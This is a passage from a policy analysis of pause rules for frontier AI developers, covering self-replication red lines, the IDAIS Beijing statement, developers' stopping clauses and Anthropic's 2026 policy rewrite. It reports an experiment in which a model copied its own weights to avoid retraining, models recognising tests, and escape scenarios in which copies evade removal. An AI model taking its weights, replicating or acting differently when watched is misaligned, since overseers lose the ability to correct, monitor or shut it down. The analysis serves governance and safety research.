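Even if removal is 90% likely to work, the 10% chance of failure accounts for $10 billion of the $11.8 billion in expected damage. So the argument for pausing requires only serious doubt that removal would work.

The table also shows what a government could gain by preparing for an escape. Gruetzemacher recommends measures such as physical shutdown controls for energy supplies and cryptographic authorisation built into the hardware of autonomous systems, which would turn some impossible recoveries into costly ones. He considers this politically easier than a pause. But these recoveries could cost far more than $2 billion, since the most severe class of response in his framework includes shutting down power and industrial production.

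The illustration assumes that the pause prevents every escape that would otherwise occur. If it prevents only half of them, the break-even probability doubles, to 0.4% when no copies can be removed. If the developer restarts with the same safeguards and no new knowledge, the pause only postpones the danger, and no probability of escape would justify it.

Gan also builds his model around the fact that the value of extra time depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In one of his scenarios, based on judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. A lab that did safety research first and then resumed development could reduce this to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including all the value of the first two years. Those figures depend on the forecasters'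 opinions, but they show how much a pause could achieve if safety research is productive enough.

If a review panel estimated *p* and did this calculation only after the test, its estimate would usually be largely a guess. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of escape is below one in 500, testers would need about 1,500 independent trials without an escape (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 5%), under conditions like those in which an escape might happen. A panel with a few weeks could rarely get such evidence, and its members might be under pressure to continue. These problems are a better reason for fixing the response in advance than irreversibility alone.

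A weakness of this calculation is that the answer depends on *L*. Anyone who assumes a large enough loss can justify a pause at any probability, however small. If an irreversible escape would do only $1 billion of damage, the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 20%. Advocates of a pause therefore need to explain what the copies would do after escaping.

### The Beijing statement of March 2024

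Leading scientists endorsed a red line at self-replication well before most experiments on it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) is the organisers' account of the second International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting, which the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. The first, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", rules out AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems with similar or greater abilities. The other four concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception.

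According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed. They included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and UK government officials. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic.

Without the exception for human approval, the line would forbid routine engineering, since a company copies its model whenever it adds a server. But the exception requires approval *and* assistance, so a model that gets permission and then does all the work itself doesn't meet it. The statement also concerns what a system "should be able to" do, which suggests that having the ability crosses the line, even if the model never uses it. The organisers read it this way and describe a ban on developing systems that can autonomously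 replicate. On that reading, the modest open-weight models in the Fudan experiments had already crossed the line.

The signatories did not give a test for self-replication or say what a developer must do if it found that ability. They asked for ways to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. Most of their proposals were for governments. Countries would register large models and training runs, and their access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that their regulations met shared standards. The signatories wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Another statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, calls for developers to demonstrate this to their own country's authorities.

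The Beijing text contains no argument for treating replication differently from other dangers. It is good evidence that scientists and former officials from rival countries could agree on this red line, but it does little to support the four premises.

### Objections to stopping at self-replication

A model may be able to copy itself but never try to. UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A stop triggered by ability alone could therefore hold back a model that would have caused no harm.

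The reply is that a model's inclinations can change, and tests for them are unreliable. The same paper describes an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Models also now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour during an evaluation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

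*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people may also release a highly autonomous system on purpose. Harm can also occur without a hostile aim. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports on offline reconstructions of accidents involving AI agents. Most of the incidents that did real harm had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. An agent could leave unwanted copies running in the same way. Good behaviour is therefore a poor reason to continue, though strong security around a closed model would still be a good one.

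A stronger objection to pausing at self-replication is that replication alone may do little harm. Barnett, who wants governments to act early, concedes that some replicating systems might spread widely but still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. METR's 2024 work on rogue replication concerned agents that also acquire resources and evade shutdown, so copying was only one part of the threat. A halt triggered by copying alone would stop work on models too weak to do serious harm.

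*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) replies that other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks, whereas replication lets a system operate beyond human control. Developers could no longer correct its behaviour by monitoring access or shutting down a server. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a less dramatic danger, in which agents that an organisation believes it has shut down persist as a "shadow population", using resources and taking actions for which others may hold the organisation responsible. Replication makes a dangerous model worse, but it doesn't make a weak model dangerous, so a sensible trigger would require more than copying, such as the ability to survive attempts at removal or to do serious damage.

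Ordinary malware already replicates, and societies have managed to live with it. Defenders can also look for signs such as very large file transfers and heavy load on graphics chips, although large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. But the Kimwolf botnet shows that malware can spread a long way before anyone contains it, and a language model could also vary its approach. In the Palisade experiments, copies set themselves up in different ways and used several methods to transfer their weights, so one detection rule would not have caught them all. The comparison with malware makes recovery from an early outbreak look likely, which weakens the first premise for the models of 2026. It offers less reassurance about a model that can find new weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them.

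Open-weight models may cross the red line whatever one company does. If an equally capable model is already spreading, another escape adds less damage, and the case for a costly pause is weaker. A pause would still prevent some harm if the company's closed model is more capable than the open ones, because its copies could be harder to remove. If it is not more capable, publishing weights is the decision that most needs a rule. Barnett also rates publication as almost impossible to reverse when the model is catastrophically dangerous. A company's own framework cannot bind other publishers, but the national rules that the Beijing signatories wanted could.

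A pause also delays defensive uses of AI. The mildest responses in Gruetzemacher's framework include deploying AI against the escaped system, and a developer that has paused its best model cannot use it for that. Suppose the pause in the second illustration also delays security fixes that would have prevented $1 billion of damage. Its cost rises to $1.2 billion, and the break-even probability for an irreversible escape rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. Advocates can reply that pausing one model leaves defenders with all the earlier ones, and that the developer can use the idle chips for safety research. This reduces the cost but doesn't eliminate it, and a longer pause costs more.

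A related objection is that stopping too early wastes a chance to learn. A 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. *Technology Speed Limits* judges that call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But the risk may have been large even though it turned out well. The letter also called for an immediate pause, whereas a rule tied to self-replication would let developers keep learning until a model showed that ability.

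### AI research and cyber capability

Several people who favour red lines think AI-run AI research is a more serious danger than self-replication. Segerie, a campaigner behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, argues that AI systems cannot yet replicate at full scale on the internet, but that self-improvement is close and potentially catastrophic. The Beijing signatories put self-replication and self-improvement under the same red line. Barnett considers a model that could automate AI research catastrophically dangerous even if its developer never releases it, because running it could be enough to drive rapid progress.

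Research shares much of what makes replication alarming. Nobody can recall a discovery once it has spread, and each improvement can speed up the next while a panel deliberates. However, a late halt is more likely to work on research than on replication. Until the results leave the company, the research depends on the developer's own computers, which the developer can turn off. The developer can't do the same to escaped copies, because they run on other people's machines.

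The bigger difficulty with research is knowing when to stop, because AI takes over the work gradually. Segerie doesn't think a line has to mark a natural boundary. He points to the nuclear and aerospace industries, where a limit might be a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year but could as easily have been one in 100,000. An arbitrary limit still has to be measured, though, so a halt is easier to write for replication than for research, even if uncontrolled research could do more harm.

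Cyber capability has become a more urgent concern. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports on the fifth meeting in the series that produced the Beijing red lines. The signatories warned that within a year, attackers with little technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities. They mentioned loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

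Urgency alone doesn't justify a halt. People can often repair the damage from a cyberattack, and defenders need the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. Stopping all work on a capable model would lose much of this defensive benefit, so restricting who can use its cyber abilities looks like a better first response. But if the model can break through its developer's security, take its own weights and keep copies running elsewhere, its cyber skill supplies the part of self-replication that no published test of a leading closed model has shown. The argument for stopping before judging the risk then applies in full.

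## What do developers' frameworks say must stop, and when?

Most developers promise in their frameworks to stop something under some conditions, but hardly any list self-replication as one. The usual conditions are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

### Which companies promise to stop what

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had conditions for halting both release and development. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean firm Naver had conditions only for halting release. Nvidia and the coding-model developer Magic had conditions only for halting development, and Cohere had none for either.

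METR gives separate reasons for stopping release and stopping training. Releasing a model without good enough safeguards lets many people misuse it. Training becomes hazardous when the developer can't protect the weights from theft, and some problems, such as a model that hides its aims, can only be found and corrected during training. G42 likewise restricts release if it cannot provide the release safeguards a model needs, and pauses further development if it cannot provide the security. Microsoft makes a broader promise to pause both development and release when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, and to wait until methods for reducing that risk have improved.

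METR counted generously. It included Nvidia for mentioning ways to pause development "when necessary", although Nvidia doesn't specify when that would be. It included Google DeepMind for describing when a model's risk is acceptable for further development, although the clause doesn't order anyone to stop if the risk is unacceptable. The other six companies it counted each named a circumstance in which they would stop development. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that METR counted.

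Magic, one of the smaller companies, has one of the most mechanical rules. Once its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Magic must have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. If the tests aren't ready, it halts further development until they are. Anyone who knows the score and the state of the tests can tell whether the halt applies. But the rule only requires Magic to test for dangerous capabilities, and a separate clause covers what happens if it finds any.

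### The strongest clauses compared

The table compares the strongest stopping clauses in five large developers' frameworks. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the older version of Anthropic's framework follow the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

| Framework | Trigger | Action | What stops | Who decides | Resumption condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | A model needs Level 3 security that Anthropic cannot yet provide | Use interim measures or, failing those, delete the weights; pause training of equally capable models | Training and storage | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures | Level 3 security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient |
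| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Any circumstances Anthropic thinks appropriate | Anthropic is free to pause | Development | Anthropic | Anthropic's judgement |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches the Critical level in a tracked category | Halt | Further development | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
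| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model reaches a critical capability level for misuse or AI research | Continue only if the risk is acceptable | Further development or release, by implication | Google DeepMind | The company judges its safeguards and security adequate |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario that could lead to catastrophe | Pause and investigate, then stop if nothing else stands in the way of the catastrophe | Development | Meta | Meta has identified adequate safeguards, or finds that other barriers remain |
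| xAI | A model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, or is dishonest at least half the time on a test called MASK | Do not release | Release | xAI | The rate falls below the limit |

None of these clauses is an outright ban. Anthropic's older rule was probably the strictest, because it could require the company to delete a model it had already built, though only as a last resort. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could first approve interim measures that gave the same protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic thought these measures were unlikely to fail.

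Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around published safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its released models. According to its notes on later versions (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 clarifies that the company is "free to" pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. That gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to, since any company may pause its own work. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of the risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. Such a review could expose a poor judgement, but the notes don't describe any power to order a stop. The most recent version on Anthropic's list, 3.3, took effect on 26 May 2026 and mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological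 weapons.

Meta's rule combines a pause-then-judge rule with a halt. When a model appears able to carry out a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If there are none, development stays stopped until Meta has identified adequate safeguards. If there are some, Meta adds the new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again, so an investigation can change the rule that triggered it. That may be a sensible correction if the original scenario was unrealistic, but it also gives Meta a way out of the halt when it would lose the most by continuing it.

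xAI's numbers leave the least room for argument, but a clear limit can still be a weak one. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, would be within xAI's limit for release. The dishonesty limit belongs to xAI's rules on loss of control, so a developer can cover that danger in its framework without asking whether a model could copy itself. xAI's limits also apply only to release, so they would not stop it from training a model that failed both tests.

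Google DeepMind's clause leaves the most to the company's judgement. The company may accept a model's risk if it has applied the recommended level of security, or if it otherwise considers its security adequate. For models whose weights it wants to publish, it may also accept the risks if it decides that the benefits outweigh them. These are examples, so other justifications may be possible.

### OpenAI's instruction to halt at Critical

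OpenAI's clause has the plainest wording in the table. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three "tracked categories" of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the instruction in all three categories is then to "halt further development".

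In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this means the halt ends once OpenAI has described the safeguards and controls on paper, even if engineers need another six months to build them. Another passage fills part of this gap by requiring that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of a Critical model during its development. Whether they do so is a matter of judgement, so the halt ends much as it would under a pause-then-judge rule.

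The people who make that judgement all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. It must try to keep these "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes a long halt harder to recommend. According to the passages METR quotes, the chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process.

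The group also decides whether a model has reached Critical. It starts from test scores that OpenAI chose in advance as warning signs, but it weighs all the evidence and may ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI sensibly treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

One of OpenAI's two triggers for AI self-improvement could also come very late. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it has sped up progress to five times the 2024 rate "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of that rate is a new generation of model every four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the developer would have produced about three generations before meeting the second condition. OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator and intends the first to give an earlier warning, but the first depends much more on judgement.

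OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. The halt at Critical was therefore partly a placeholder for rules OpenAI had not yet written. In August 2026, the company announced that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, while version 2 of the framework was still in place.

### A second framework for regulators

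OpenAI wrote another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI has named this document as its framework under the act. It covers less severe disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model until further safeguards have reduced it.

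The legal framework doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to halt development. It allows OpenAI to approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which only suggests that development should otherwise stop. The clear instruction to halt is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and as sometimes going beyond what the law requires. A Californian official trying to enforce a halt would therefore probably have a weaker text to rely on than OpenAI's voluntary promises suggest.

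The European Union's code of practice covers development more directly. In the passage METR quotes, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Developers make this determination themselves, but they must make it before continuing to train a model as well as before selling it. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

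### Has OpenAI published the rewrite?

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its 2025 Preparedness Framework by late November 2026, though it has described some of its newer practices in separate posts. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in both training and release, but gave no date. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the new version will keep the instruction to halt at Critical.

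One of these practices includes a small stopping rule. OpenAI now monitors training and testing that involve tools, for all models above a certain capability. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the rule is triggered by something the model has done, the company doesn't first have to determine what the model is capable of. The burden of proof is also on the people who want to continue. But the rule stops only that activity, which may be a single test, and development of the model can continue.

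The other new practices require approval before work continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company was still working on a framework to make the practice official. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes three stages, in which a model is first confined to research, then made available to employees, and finally released. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

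If OpenAI builds its new framework around such reviews, work would require approval even if nobody had shown that a model was at Critical. This could make the stopping rule stricter, which would help when tests underestimate what a model can do. But the rule could also become looser, because work could resume on whatever evidence the reviewers find convincing at the time. OpenAI adds that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so the group might not have to examine each one.

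OpenAI has also proposed rules for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would give developers a common scale, but two models with the same perplexity could differ in their ability to self-replicate, which also depends on their tools and later training.

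### What happened to self-replication as a trigger

Self-replication was much more prominent in the early frameworks. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs of it were enough to put a model at Level 3, where the company had to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. A model showed such signs if it completed half of a set of autonomy tests.

The October 2024 version turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it no longer triggered Level 3 safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. The checkpoint also measured a broader ability, general software work, using tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model could therefore reach it without being able to keep a copy of itself running.

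After the first year, Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. It also acknowledged that it had replaced the autonomy tasks in the 2023 policy, which it called placeholders, with tests it thought gave a stronger assessment. An ambiguity in the policy could have required it to update the text first. This shows one drawback of writing a precise trigger early, because the developer must later choose between using a test it considers poor and changing its own rule. METR lists only three threats that Anthropic's policy covered by version 2.2: weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and cyberattacks.

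OpenAI took a similar path. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed replication in a category called Model Autonomy. A model reached the Critical level if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, and OpenAI would not develop such a model further unless safeguards reduced the risk. The 2025 version split the category into three. Self-improvement became a tracked category with its own instruction to halt. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" and "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long plan without direction, became research categories. The split separated replication from self-improvement, which the Beijing scientists had placed under a single red line a year earlier.

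OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for stopping work in a research category. OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. If a model turned out to have the full ability to replicate itself, the response OpenAI lists is to make self-replication a tracked category. OpenAI would then have to write thresholds and safeguards for a danger that was already present.

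OpenAI's stated reason was that the ways replication could cause severe harm were not yet well enough understood. A tracked category must meet five criteria: the harm must be plausible, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy, and tests must be able to measure the abilities that lead to it. OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria replication failed to meet.

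OpenAI's decision not to track self-replication is easier to defend on severity than on measurability. Copies of a weak model would be unlikely to kill thousands of people, but researchers can test replication fairly directly, whereas one of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement takes months to appear. The case for calling replication irreversible is also as strong as it is for cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, both of which OpenAI tracks.

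OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes the most likely method, which is breaking into other machines. To qualify, a model must survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, without using abilities from the tracked categories. Cybersecurity is one of those categories, so a model that replicated by hacking, as the models in Palisade's experiments did, would come under the cybersecurity thresholds instead. OpenAI's framework would therefore require a halt at self-replication only indirectly, if the model's hacking ability reached Critical. A model that spread through badly protected household devices might not need that much skill.

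When METR first compared developers' frameworks, in August 2024, it gave autonomous replication as an example of the capabilities developers used as thresholds. By December 2025, only Magic, out of the twelve developers METR compared, listed it as a separate threat. Microsoft covered "advanced autonomy", and Naver and xAI covered loss of control, so some of the others might deal with replication under a wider heading.

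These differences would have practical consequences for the developer in the earlier example, whose half-trained model passes a replication test on a Tuesday:

- Under Magic's policy, the company would adopt safety measures if the risk had passed its red line. In the worst case these include delaying or pausing development until it had reduced or contained the danger.
- Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the test result might lead to a new tracked category, but no existing clause on replication would stop the training run.
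- Under Meta's framework, which covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, replication would not matter unless it helped someone carry out one of those threats.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, kept self-replication in their joint framework. Its yellow and red lines create three zones. Developers can release models in the green zone with ordinary monitoring. They must strengthen safeguards and control release in the yellow zone, and suspend development, release or both in the red zone. The laboratory's 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put most models in the green zone for self-replication and some reasoning models in the yellow. No model it tested crossed a red line.

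This is the closest any of these frameworks comes to a graduated response that ends in a red line, though a developer could comply by suspending release while continuing to train the model. The laboratory's results contrast with the Fudan team's claim that much weaker models had already crossed the self-replication red line. Both groups used the term "red line", but they differed on how capable a model must be to cross one.

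### Clauses about what rivals do

Several frameworks let a developer take a rival's conduct into account. OpenAI's 2025 version has the most detailed clause of this kind, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

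The clause doesn't mention the halt at Critical, but it could shorten that halt, which ends when OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, because a lower standard is easier to specify. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival prevents two developers from undercutting each other in turn. But it ties the minimum to the least careful company, so one reckless release could lower it for every developer with such a clause.

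A second, less noticed passage in the same framework covers how the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In each such decision, the group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The passage does not separately require OpenAI to announce that a rival's conduct affected the decision. The group could therefore approve a release partly because similar models were already available, without OpenAI formally lowering its standards.

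Anthropic's policy from October 2024 until the 2026 rewrite had a comparable clause. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

Other companies refer to rivals less openly. Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. Each company could then point to weak security across the industry to justify its own. Meta's stop applies if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that the stop didn't apply.

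OpenAI defines High for biology by comparing the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind likewise compares one of its weapons thresholds with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's release cannot raise the level at which a model counts as dangerous, though the release may still affect what the developer does next.

The reasoning behind these clauses works better for misuse than for self-replication. If a terrorist can already get advice from one chatbot, a second chatbot with the same advice may add little danger. But a second model that could escape adds to the risk from the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model has a 5% chance of escaping in a year, and a developer's own model has a 0.1% chance with full safeguards and a 1% chance with weaker ones. If the two escapes are independent, the chance of at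 least one is 5.1% with full safeguards and 5.95% with weaker ones. That increase is almost as large as the rise from 0.1% to 1% that would occur without the rival.

The rival's carelessness does little to reduce the extra danger, though it makes that danger look small by comparison. A developer that restores self-replication as a trigger therefore has little reason to apply its usual rival clause to that trigger, unless the rival's model has already escaped or the developer wants to avoid losing business.

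## What happened when pause rules were tested in 2026?

Two pause rules came under pressure in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February, apparently without ever having used it. OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical level became relevant in August, when the company could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached it. Both companies also stopped or delayed work at other times that year, mostly when no capability threshold required it.

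### What Anthropic gave up in February

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

The promise always had an exception, which was narrow at first. Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for GovAI, an AI governance research institute. They note that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

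Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest:

- It keeps its existing Level 3 protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.
- If a model could tamper with the training or release of its successors, Anthropic will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors them.
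- If a competitor has a more effective safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

The more demanding measures became recommendations to the industry. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even governments from stealing a model's weights. Another is that at certain thresholds a developer should have a "strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations, but it doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally.

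In place of the pause, Anthropic offers more information about its decisions. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models and any internal ones that add significant risk. In each report, it estimates the overall risk and explains why it chose to continue. If part of the reason is that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic can therefore declare the industry's risk unacceptably high and still release its own model.

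Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not hard commitments, though the company says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

The change is clearest in the rules on automated AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 sets a single, higher threshold, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. At that point Anthropic has to pursue the relevant goals on its Roadmap, which is a lighter requirement than the affirmative case.

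One duty to delay seems to have survived in an appendix on competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post that imagines how a future pause might unfold, quotes the appendix as requiring Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while it holds a lead. The delay ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or when it loses its lead, so it would have no duty to delay if it were level with its rivals.

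### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the general form of if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite after joining Anthropic. The main justification, as Williams and Freund report it, was that the level of danger depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

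Karnofsky added that the company had not known enough to choose binding commitments well, and had sometimes chosen badly. Reaching Level 3 security took a great deal of effort, and he thinks Level 5, the highest RAND standard, is not currently possible. A rule that made training wait for Level 5 would have paused it indefinitely.

Anthropic reviewed the policy's first two years and found that it had led the company to build stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own frameworks, and states had written the idea into law. But the tests had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, admitted that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

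These reasons support different amounts of change. If Level 5 security is impossible, Anthropic had grounds to remove that requirement. If it wrote some thresholds badly, it could have rewritten them and kept its general promise to stop whenever it judged a risk unacceptable. Only the argument from competition explains why it dropped that promise.

### Was it a broken promise?

Many people had understood the old policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the fullest case against Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on 1 April 2026. He argues that the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for developers to cooperate later with each other and with governments.

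In an earlier public exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment to pause scaling or delay release. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Habryka is recalling private conversations, but Hubinger's public comment fits his account.

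Hubinger has since said he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. The text supports him, because every version allowed Anthropic to revise the policy. But a rule that Anthropic would drop when it became hard to follow was of little use to people who had joined the company or defended it partly because of the pause commitment. Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong writer, said he had seen this happen before. In 2022, employees had reassured him that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the scaling policy instead.

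The old escape clause is a weak defence, because in it Anthropic had said only that it might follow a reckless rival. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first unless others explicitly commit to holding back.

Several of the critics didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said people should still hold the company accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the rule just before a release. He now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic took a long pause that significantly hurt the company.

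Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable as they studied the new policy. They write that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added very little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third choice, and they especially valued the Risk Reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

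They still had serious reservations. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, and version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances. They suggested Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing very capable models. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

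Williams and Freund's verdict depends largely on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under the old policy. If they are right, the company gave up little by replacing it. But if there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have stopped when a model was truly dangerous, the reports are a poor substitute, because reporting an unacceptable risk doesn't stop anything. Williams and Freund partly concede this, since they expect a pause to alarm governments and the public far more than a report would.

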